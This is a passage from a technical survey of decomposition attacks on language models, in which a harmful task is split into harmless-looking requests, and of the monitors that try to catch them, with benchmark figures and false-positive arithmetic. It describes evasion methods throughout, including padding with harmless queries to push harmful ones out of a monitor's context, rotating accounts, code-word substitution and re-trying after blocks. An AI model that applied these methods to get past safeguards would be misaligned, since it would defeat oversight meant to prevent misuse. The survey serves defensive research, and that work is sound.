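| Attacker, one conversation | harmless | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Attacker, three conversations on one account | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| Attacker, three accounts | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| Three employees, one account | harmless | harmless | harmless, though it has all three pieces | harmless |

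For the attacker, the label changes to "harmful" at the first level that contains all three pieces, which is never a single message. The last row shows the risk of false positives, since a monitor that labelled accounts by the pieces they had received would flag three innocent people.

A developer could copy the attacker's label down to his messages, so that his request for A counts as harmful and a student's does not. But if both use the same words, the training data then contains the same text with both labels. The best score a classifier can give to a text $x$ is the share of its senders who are attackers,

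$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid x) = \frac{n_{\text{attack}}(x)}{n_{\text{attack}}(x) + n_{\text{benign}}(x)}.$$

If one request for A in 10,000 comes from an attacker, every request for A scores 0.0001, including the student's, so any threshold blocks all of them or none.

The developer could instead label only the request that completes the task as harmful. Sun and colleagues use an imaginary monitor of this kind as a reference point. It has information on who pools which answers and refuses only the completing request, so it stops every attack and refuses nobody else. But which request completes the task depends on the order, so the same request for C is labelled harmful if the attacker makes it last but not if he makes it first.

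### Completion sets

A completion set is a set of pieces that is enough to finish the task, but would not be if any piece were removed. In the example it is {A, B, C}. If a fourth piece D could replace C, {A, B, D} would be another completion set, and a provider that refused only C would not stop anyone who knew about D. Refusing A would block both sets.

Any two of the three pieces achieve nothing, so the harm belongs to the whole set, and it makes no sense to call a request for A one-third harmful. This all-or-nothing account suits programs, but when the pieces are facts that improve a guess, the leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues describes the harm better.

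### Who holds the pieces

A completion set is dangerous only when a single access coalition, meaning a party that can combine the answers, receives the whole set. The coalition may be one person with several accounts or several people who share their answers.

The service sees only linkable groups, which are sets of requests it can connect using its own rules about accounts, timing, routing and other metadata. A linkable group can be too small, as when an attacker uses three accounts that the service can't connect, or too large, as with the shared company account, which is one linkable group containing three access coalitions. Linking requests more freely will catch more attackers but also group more unrelated users together.

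Matched controls are benign requests for a piece that an attacker also needs, and they test whether a monitor can tell the two kinds of request apart. A control has to ask for exactly the same piece, so Sun and colleagues accepted a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They also rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising the attacker's phrasing.

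Without matched controls, a monitor can score well on a test set by refusing whole subjects. Suppose every attack in the set concerns network security, and the benign requests are for recipes and travel plans. A monitor that refuses everything about network security would catch every attack without refusing a benign request, but on a real service it would also refuse network administrators' legitimate questions about their work.

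Adding a realistic mix of ordinary traffic barely exposes the problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of benign requests that ask for one of the pieces, $m$ the share of those that the monitor blocks, and $b$ the share of all other benign requests that it blocks. The overall false-positive rate per request is

$$\beta = \pi m + (1 - \pi)\, b.$$

If 0.5% of benign requests ask for a piece and the monitor blocks exactly those requests, $\beta$ is only 0.5%, even though the monitor has refused everyone with an innocent use for the piece. A study therefore has to report $m$ separately.

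### What replaces the pixel limit

Research on adversarial images had a convenient convention. The attacker could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, commonly 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes robustness as the worst change in a model's output that such an attacker can cause. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and the set $C(x)$ of permitted alterations, that is

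$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs.

Real attackers need not respect the limit on pixel changes, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls robustness within it necessary but not sufficient. But the limit made results comparable, because two defences tested at 8/255 faced equally constrained attackers. It also made errors easy to identify. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong, which would not be true if the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog.

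Rando and colleagues point out that a jailbreak has no original prompt to stay close to, because a harmful answer is forbidden whatever the prompt was. Without some restriction, asking a model to repeat harmful text the attacker had typed in would count as an attack.

Decomposition is further still from the image problem, since every answer may be one that the provider is happy to give. What a study can fix instead is the attacker's resources, the defender's view and the meaning of success. A complete threat model answers these questions:

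- What can the attacker do unaided? If he can finish the task alone, his success reveals nothing about the victim model or its safeguards.
- How many requests and retries does he have? A safeguard that blocks half of all requests at random stops most attackers who get one try per piece, but 91% of those who can try five times for each of three pieces succeed. Sun and colleagues also count the attacker's padding requests, computing, time and money over the whole campaign.
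- How many identities can he use, and can the service connect them? A monitor that works on one account's history may fail as soon as the attacker opens a second.
- What span of traffic does the defender see? It may be one exchange, a conversation, an account or all accounts, and the record may go back an hour or a year. A monitor that receives the complete attack in one file has been spared the work of finding the pieces.
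- Who combines the answers? If the victim model does, an output filter can inspect the result. If the attacker does it on his own computer, the provider never sees it. If nobody does, there is no attack.
- What counts as success? The same attack can score zero on one measure and 90% on another.

These answers fix how strong an attacker a defence against decomposition has to withstand, as the pixel limit did for images. They are harder to standardise than the pixel limit, which is one number, because two studies of decomposition can differ in six ways, any one of which may reverse the result.

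Which tasks count as harmful remains an open question. Pramod and colleagues write that nobody can know every harmful intent in advance, so any written policy is incomplete. They expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety because a real attacker can pick a goal the policy omits.

### Three ways to count success

In most jailbreak studies, a language model judges one output at a time. This method cannot detect a decomposition attack in which every answer is permitted, and it can also score jailbreaks wrongly. According to Rando and colleagues, many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same answers.

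A second method tests whether the combined result works. Sun and colleagues required each piece of code to pass its own tests and the assembled program to pass another. They also recorded a looser kind of success, in which the victim model grants every request the attacker needs, so that a defence does not get credit when the model's code happens to contain a bug. Testing the combined result, as DecompBench also did, is more objective than relying on a judge's opinion, but it requires a task whose result can be checked.

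Neither method reveals whether the attacker needed the victim model. Uplift does, by subtracting what he can achieve alone. For a set of tasks $T$,

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{unaided}}(T),$$

where each $r$ is the share of tasks completed correctly. When GLM-5 delegated disguised Cybench assignments to GPT-5.2, for example, the completion rate was 90% but the uplift was zero.

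### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD), a set of multiple-choice questions built to measure uplift and detection together. The paper first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, and a revision followed in April 2026.

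They wanted questions that strong, safety-trained models refuse and that weak models cannot answer. Existing sets failed one condition or the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the set that Glukhov and colleagues used. When a model answers directly, an attacker has no reason to split the question, and a defender has no forbidden goal to detect. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, most of the models tested scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of what an attacker gains from a frontier model.

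Brown and colleagues built the set by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous. They kept a question if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and two weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. The agreement check helps exclude questions that nobody could answer. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates reported in the main text survived (the appendix lists 7,500), leaving 50 biology questions and 15 on computer security. For a separate set of 126 easier biology questions, the difficulty test used a weaker model.

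The answer key marks as "correct" the option on which the three strong models agreed, and no expert wrote it. One of the three, GPT-4.1, had also written the question. Some evidence suggests that the key is sound. Across ten models, scores on the BSD biology questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability on biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model that scored close to chance on these questions. It split each question, sent the parts to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. An improved version used more subquestions and a model trained to split questions. For comparison, the researchers ran four jailbreaks with the same limit of twelve calls per question. The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly.

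| Victim model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
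| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, the newest model in the table and the one that refused most. The improved version also won clearly on o3. On the other models, the best jailbreak did about as well or better.

Brown and colleagues define uplift as the gain over the 25% an attacker would get by guessing. GPT-5's score rises from 1.3% on direct questions to 50.6% under the attack, so its uplift is about 26 percentage points. The direct score can fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On o3-mini the uplift is about 56 points, but an attacker could get nearly all of that by asking directly. Uplift measures how much a model helps, and the direct score is also needed to see how much of that help came from the attack.

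Brown and colleagues also had Qwen answer its own subquestions, a check missing from the earlier leakage experiment. Qwen scored only 28% to 33%, so most of the gain on GPT-5 came from GPT-5's answers rather than from working in steps.

Attackers with better models gained less. Qwen3-235B, a much larger downloadable model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 34% to 71%, but its unaided score was low partly because it refused questions. An attacker could train those refusals away, so some of the measured uplift exists only because the test used an unmodified model.

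The subquestions were also less innocuous than the theory requires. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%, refusing or otherwise failing to answer the rest. BSD therefore tests a mixture of permitted and suspicious requests. On the easier biology set, jailbreaking the subquestions as well raised the score against Llama 3.1 8B from 84% to 87%. For computer security the uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

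For the detection tests, Brown and colleagues gave each subquestion the same label as its parent question, so subquestions from BSD counted as unsafe and those from WMDP as safe. Given one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 ranked a random unsafe subquestion above a random safe one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 76%. For jailbreak prompts, the figure was 71% before training and 89% after.

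The safe parts cover related subjects, which makes the test harder than one with random traffic. However, they are not matched controls, because they do not request the same pieces as the unsafe parts, so Llama Guard may have learned that harder or more specialised questions tend to be unsafe.

The next defence read each user's most recent queries, up to as many as fit in the monitor's context. It worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when the attacker sent enough harmless ones to push the harmful ones out of the context. Brown and colleagues therefore built a buffer that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and gives them to a model that judges the user. The buffer raised the ranking score from 71% to 86% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 76% to 79% with the trained Llama Guard.

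At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful cases, 13% to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct, even when only one in 4,000 of an attacker's queries was harmful. Dilution affected the one-prompt classifier far more, and its precision fell from 16% to almost zero as harmful queries became rarer. The buffer still raises four to seven false alarms for each real one, and the ratio would be worse on a service with a smaller share of attackers. The paper calls the share of wrong flags a "false-positive rate", which is misleading because that term normally means the share of innocent users who are flagged.

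The buffer rests on two assumptions: harmful requests look at least slightly more suspicious than innocent ones, and all of an attacker's requests come from an identity the provider can trace. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate accounts, though this would take effort and might itself attract attention.

### Who decides what a user intended

When a student and an attacker send the same words, a label for intent can still distinguish them, and the builder of a synthetic dataset can choose that label. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) assigns each interaction a label, such as benign or malicious, before a language model writes the text. A later check rejects any sample that does not contain enough evidence for its label. A malicious interaction that used only the student's words would presumably fail this check, so the dataset would include only attackers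 whose text reveals their intent.

An annotator labeling existing conversations has to infer intent. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) label intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) separately from content (harmful material in the conversation). The two labels distinguish a harmful request that the model refused from one that it answered. But if an attacker spreads parts of a harmful task that each look harmless over three conversations, an annotator using this scheme would find neither harmful intent nor harmful content in any of them and would label all three clean.

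Pramod and colleagues label conversations by what the agent did, regardless of what the user wanted. They made copies of harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing, and they count a conversation as benign if the agent refuses at the first harmful step. This avoids guessing at the user's motives, but the moment of harm is still hard to locate. When two language models marked where the agent first committed to something harmful, they chose the same message in 27 of 40 conversations.

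People disagree even about fairly open requests. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators detailed written rules and 392 conversations from HarmBench. Three people disagreed about intent in 30% of cases for non-violent crime and 2% for hate speech. Three language models given the same rules disagreed in 8% and 1%. People repeatedly filed conversations under a neighbouring category, an error that better procedures could prevent. But no set of rules would help with a lone request for A, because three readers could agree that it was harmless and all be wrong about the person who sent it.

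A written explanation of intent may add no information beyond the harm label. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), one set of instructions gives a language model the experts' harm label and tells it to argue for that label without mentioning that the label was provided. The resulting explanation may be useful for training a classifier, but it is not independent evidence of what the user meant.

An annotator cannot know what the user has asked elsewhere, whether the user really has the job they claim, or how the answer will be used. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. His questions to ChatGPT included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people ask before a holiday. The case does not show much uplift, since a web search would also have answered that question, but it shows how little one message can reveal.

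A provider with an account's full history may also have to guess how its model's outputs were used. OpenAI describes operators who, after its model refused their direct requests for malicious software, obtained building-block code that they "likely assembled into malicious workflows". It calls some of their other code "not inherently malicious" unless someone misuses it outside the platform, where the company cannot watch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly encounters attackers who appear to use several AI models, in which case no single provider has a record of every piece.

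## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A decomposition attack within one conversation leaves all its requests in one transcript, so a monitor can catch it without linking any accounts.

### Judging everything so far

The simplest such monitor checks the whole conversation so far after every turn. Given messages A, B and C, it checks A alone, then A and B, and covers all three only in the last check.

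Checking the whole conversation after every message takes more computing, because the monitor rereads old messages. For twenty messages of equal length, it processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ messages' worth of text instead of 20, unless it can store and reuse earlier work. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of one, the monitor would flag $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of innocent ten-turn conversations. The real figure would be lower, because successive checks read mostly the same text and tend to make the same errors, but the false-positive rate per conversation can still be well above the rate per check.

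Monitors can detect some multi-turn attacks without reading earlier turns. *THRD* (2026) applied two single-turn defences separately at each turn of a conversation. The results suggested that they could detect the patterns left by one automated attack, Tempest, but they were limited against X-Teaming's escalation across turns.

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that judges the accumulated requests as each new one arrives. The monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a version split into benign-looking subtasks. Against GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average. The researchers call defending against such attacks "surprisingly easy". Their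 monitor had a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and they claim that it cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

An attacker can try to hide the harmful subtasks among unrelated ones. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that their monitor remained robust to many random tasks, even combined with automated red teaming. This does not contradict the BSD tests, where padding defeated a monitor by pushing the harmful queries out of its context.

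The 93% has to be weighed against the number of benign conversations the monitor stops. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Turn Too Late*, where they compared the sequential monitor with their own. Their benign conversations used the same technical vocabulary as the attacks. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the sequential monitor stopped 35% of the benign conversations and missed 41% of the attacks. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it stopped only 10% of the benign conversations but missed 83% of the attacks.

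These researchers tested a rival's method on their own data and chose benign conversations that were hard to tell from attacks. Ordinary chat would probably cause fewer false alarms. Still, "surprisingly easy" seems optimistic given these results, at least where honest users and attackers discuss the same subjects.

### Reading an answer with its question

The sequential monitor reads only the user's requests, so it cannot distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one. A monitor that reads only the answer lacks context from the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who told the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones, such as "food flavorings". Anthropic's earlier output classifier read the answer without the prompt, so it could not identify what the substitute words stood for.

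The exchange classifier that replaced it first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, it also checks the answer in small batches, together with the preceding conversation. This makes coded answers easier to recognise. It also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the scattered fragments often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

Anthropic tested the change with human red teamers, who looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the strategies against the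 old system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the new system, and it took 100 hours to find.

The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so some of the improvement may come from its size rather than from reading the question.

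The larger model made the new system about 50% more expensive to run. Anthropic then added a cheap classifier that screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to the larger model. This and other optimisations cut the running cost by a factor of 5.4, with about the same rate of vulnerabilities per query. The final version also uses probes, very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that this version costs a fortieth as much to run as the first exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

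An exchange classifier is good at detecting a disguised forbidden answer, but every answer in a decomposition attack is permitted. To catch the attack, a monitor has to assess the answers together and determine when the combined information is too harmful to allow.

### Stopping before the last piece

If the monitor blocks the answer about A, it refuses the student as well as the attacker. If it acts only after the attacker has received C, closing the conversation achieves nothing. The best moment to act is after the model writes the answer about C but before the service delivers it.

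Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate to find that moment. At turn $t$, it sees the earlier conversation, the new question and the answer the model proposes to give. Call all of this $x_t$, and let $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equal 1 if the information in it is enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. The turn at which to block is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

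with $t^* = \infty$ if the conversation never reaches that point. Since $x_t$ includes the proposed answer, two conversations with identical questions can have different values of $t^*$. If the model answers the question about C only in general terms, the monitor can let the answer through.

To train TurnGate, the researchers needed conversations with $t^*$ marked. They ran an automated attacker on 400 harmful goals in chemistry and computer security. After each answer, an evaluator judged whether the attacker had enough information to achieve its goal, and the conversation ended once it did. The researchers also ran the same program on 400 benign goals with similar vocabulary. With 20 conversations per goal, this produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations. TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B trained first on the correct decision at each turn and then by reinforcement learning. It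 is rewarded for passing answers before $t^*$ and blocking at $t^*$, and penalized for blocking too early, missing $t^*$ or blocking a benign conversation.

The table compares it with other monitors on dialogues from goals that were not in the training data.

| Monitor | Benign dialogues left alone | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at $t^*$ | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
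| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, also reading the answers | 82.6% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks, about half of them at exactly the right turn. The version trained only on whether each whole dialogue was harmful stopped more attacks, but it also interrupted 39% of the benign dialogues, compared with TurnGate's 17%. Labels for individual turns therefore reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

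The table is weaker evidence that reading the model's answers helps a monitor. Untrained GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the answers than when it judged the requests alone, though the two monitors also had different instructions. Shen and colleagues argue convincingly that a monitor needs the answer to identify $t^*$, but TurnGate's advantage in this comparison may come mostly from its training.

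Blocking an attacker early harms nobody directly, but it can mean that the monitor is reacting to the subject rather than the missing piece. The researchers therefore also give early blocks partial credit. In one version of the score, a block at turn 2 earns two thirds of a point if $t^*$ is 3. *SoK* similarly recommends that studies of monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful objective becomes identifiable and how much of the traffic the monitor could see.

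TurnGate also misses more attacks in subjects it wasn't trained on. It missed 50% of computer security attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 21% when trained on computer security. Training it only on computer security raised the share of chemistry attacks it missed from 12% to 41%. A provider would therefore need training data for every kind of harm it wanted to catch, including some that nobody has anticipated.

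In a live test, the automated attacker could see which answers got through, then go back and try another approach. It achieved 26% of its goals with five attempts and nearly 68% with 25. Against the next best monitor, it achieved about 77% with 25 attempts. Blocking one answer does little to stop an attacker who can start again, and Gong and colleagues point out that it leaves the attacker's feedback loop intact.

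The benign dialogues share the attacks' vocabulary but need not ask for the same pieces of information, so they are not strictly matched controls. Shen and colleagues set $t^*$ to infinity for every benign dialogue because its goal was benign, whatever information it contained. An engineer with a good reason to ask for A, B and C in one conversation could produce the same transcript as an attacker, and TurnGate would then have to stop both or neither.

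Some of the attacks are also easier to catch than the A, B and C example. In one that the paper prints in full, the last request openly states the criminal purpose, so an accurate filter on single exchanges could catch it. Two of the other monitors missed it anyway, but that doesn't show that the task requires memory.

### Detectors trained on complete conversations

A detector can also classify a conversation as a whole, without identifying the turn that completes the harm. Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security vendor Zscaler built one that needs little enough compute to run on long conversations (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026).

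The new detector reduces the computation needed to read a whole conversation. A standard language model compares every token, or word fragment, with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, that is $6144^2$, or about 38 million comparisons in each layer. The detector first reads each message separately, which takes $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million. A second network then compares the 24 message summaries and can also use individual words for detail.

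Hu and colleagues tested it on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of which were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The detector's F1 score was 0.9394, compared with 0.8691 for Claude. F1 combines the share of attacks caught, $R$, with the share of flags that are correct, $P$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

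In this test, 42% of the conversations were attacks, and 95.9% of the detector's flags were correct. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the flags would be correct. A provider could still use such a detector to choose conversations for closer inspection, but could not ban users based on its flags alone.

The comparison with Claude also gives the new detector an advantage. Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations, and the safe ones in both the training and test sets came largely from the same four public collections. They removed duplicates, but the detector had still learned what safe conversations in those collections look like. The paper's description of the test as out-of-distribution therefore seems overstated.

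When the researchers replaced the second network with a plain average of the message summaries, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Both versions used the same kind of network to read single messages, so relating the messages to one another and returning to their details accounts for much of the detector's success.

It is less clear how well the detector handles decomposition. Hu and colleagues label a training conversation as a jailbreak only if one of the model's answers contains harmful content, so they would not label a decomposition attack in which every answer is harmless on its own. Only 2,095 of the 48,339 jailbreaks in the training data, about 4%, are in the category of tasks split into innocent-looking questions. The detector also keeps only the last 24 messages, counting the model's own, and the first 256 tokens of each.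 If an attacker asked for one part of a task, chatted about something else for twelve exchanges and then asked for the other parts, the detector would no longer see the first request.

The choice of benign conversations can change the result even more. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, the 2026 study whose detector failed against Crescendo, also tested it on jailbreaks written by people. The method pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which that pairing would push the model's parameters in training. It then measures how closely this direction matches a reference direction $\mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}$, obtained from known unsafe prompts:

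$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x), \mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

The detector looked much more accurate when tested against invented benign conversations than against real ones. It scored a random attack higher than a random benign conversation 98% of the time when the benign set was 183 invented conversations, mostly short chats about things like cooking and travel. The figure fell to 76% with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. A threshold chosen on the invented conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

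This detector worked best when it scored one user message at a time, because text from harmless messages pulled the gradient away from the unsafe direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found the opposite using the model's activations rather than gradients. Harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones as the attack progressed, and were easiest to separate when the model had the full history.

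The two methods may disagree partly because they measure different things and because the gradient detector discards the model's answers. A detector given the whole conversation may still use it poorly. The *Geometry* study suggests that later turns may be easier to detect because they state the harmful intent more openly. If so, its result applies better to escalation than to a conversation that asks plainly for A, B and C and then stops.

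### Checking an agent's plan

In some multi-agent systems, a user makes one request, a lead agent writes a plan that splits up the task, and other agents carry out the steps. This gives a monitor an unusually good opportunity to check the complete plan in one place before the other agents act.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on simulated business tasks. In one, an employee asks for live customer data that board members can view on their personal devices. The lead agent plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they publish personal information without the approval company policy requires. The researchers had a language model read each plan and name the policy clause it broke. They also added fixed rules that trace where data goes, for example from a customer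 database to an external address.

The combined check caught all 10 confirmed attacks among 14 scenarios and flagged none of eight harmless plans. However, a scenario counted as a confirmed attack only if the language-model checker had already labeled its plan unsafe, so that checker could not miss any. The data-flow rules, which played no part in that definition, flagged nine of the 10. Zero false alarms in eight plans is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a check that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would pass all eight about 6% of the time.

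Ahad and colleagues conclude that no better check on single steps could close the gap, but one of their own tests suggests otherwise. A language model that examined the 14 plans step by step found a violation within a single step in every plan. The six standard classifier families may therefore have failed partly because they screened for toxic or dangerous content, not breaches of company policy. Checking a plan before carrying it out is sensible, but this study did not use live agent systems and gives little indication of how well such checks work.

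The check also works only if the lead agent is part of the monitored system. In the distributed attack on Cybench exercises, the attacker ran their own lead agent, so the provider of the worker agents never had the plan.

### A history the monitor can see

All these monitors work only if the pieces of an attack appear in a history they can read. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) makes this point about picture stories that spread hateful intent over several images. A service that keeps the user's earlier requests can judge the story so far before it draws the next panel, but a platform that receives only the finished story has to look for the harm after the images already exist.

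*SoK* divides attacks on text models into those a monitor can follow within one session and those that require it to link several. The attacker chooses which kind to use, and the kind that is harder to monitor takes almost no extra effort. If he opens a new chat for each piece, a monitor that starts afresh with every conversation can only assess one message at a time.

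## Monitors that link requests across sessions and accounts

If an attacker opens a new chat for each piece of the task but keeps using one account, the service can still read that account's history. If he also changes accounts, the service has to use the content of his requests to tell them apart from all other users' requests.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* does this on live traffic. It handles each request in five steps.

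1. A small language model reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A standard monitor does only this.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers $e_t$, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster and picks the closest, $j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$. If even that one is not similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
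4. The cluster stores its suspicious entries in order of score, without duplicates.
5. The monitor calls a second language model, the judge, if the new request looks fairly suspicious by itself or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold. The judge reads the request beside the most suspicious stored entries and allows or refuses it.

Suppose requests for A, B and C arrive from three accounts and each scores 0.3, too low for a standard monitor to flag. If all three are assigned to one cluster with a threshold of 0.8, the third request brings the cluster's total to 0.9, and the judge reads all three together. The judge is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

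This works only if the requests in an attack resemble one another. The researchers argue that subtasks inherit subtle features from the attacker's objective, and that embeddings can detect these features even when the attacker disguises each subtask. That is plausible when agents are working on the same target system, but less so when an attacker asks for three facts from different fields.

Comparing requests with cluster centres keeps the cost down. If the service has stored $N$ conversations as embeddings of $d$ numbers each, regrouping all of them for every new request takes on the order of $dN^2$ operations, and comparing the request with each of them takes $dN$. With $M$ clusters, the cost per request is

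$$T = O(1) + O(dM + M \log M) + q\,C,$$

where the first term is the suspicion score, $M \log M$ is for sorting the clusters by similarity, $C$ is the cost of calling the judge, and $q$ is 1 if the monitor calls it and 0 if not. With a million conversations in 1,000 clusters and $d = 1{,}000$, the comparison takes about a million multiplications instead of a billion, and regrouping would take about $10^{15}$. The monitor rarely calls the judge, so about 99% of requests took little longer than with a standard monitor.

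### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers hid runs of their own distributed agent attack among benign records of coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests, and they counted a benign conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
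|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At a ratio of 100 to 1 and equal false-positive rates, clustering caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred than the standard monitor, but still missed a third. When both were set to catch 85% of campaigns, clustering wrongly refused less than half as many benign conversations. The researchers say the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large.

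Clustering also caught campaigns earlier. At the 85% setting, the time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. However, this measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

The benign conversations were ordinary coding records, not matched controls. The test policy forbade exploit exercises but allowed defensive security work, which may be rare in such records. A service with many security professionals among its users would probably have more false alarms.

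### Four hundred false alarms

One of the simulated streams mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 benign ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 400 of the benign conversations, so even if it had also flagged all 272 harmful ones, only about 40% of its flags would have been correct. It may well have flagged fewer harmful conversations, since one refusal is enough to catch a campaign.

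In general, let $r$ be the number of benign conversations per harmful one, $f$ the false-positive rate and $h$ the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{h}{h + r f}.$$

The table gives the best possible case, $h = 1$, with $f$ at 1.47% throughout.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Correct flags, at most |
|---|---|
| 10 | 87% |
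| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |

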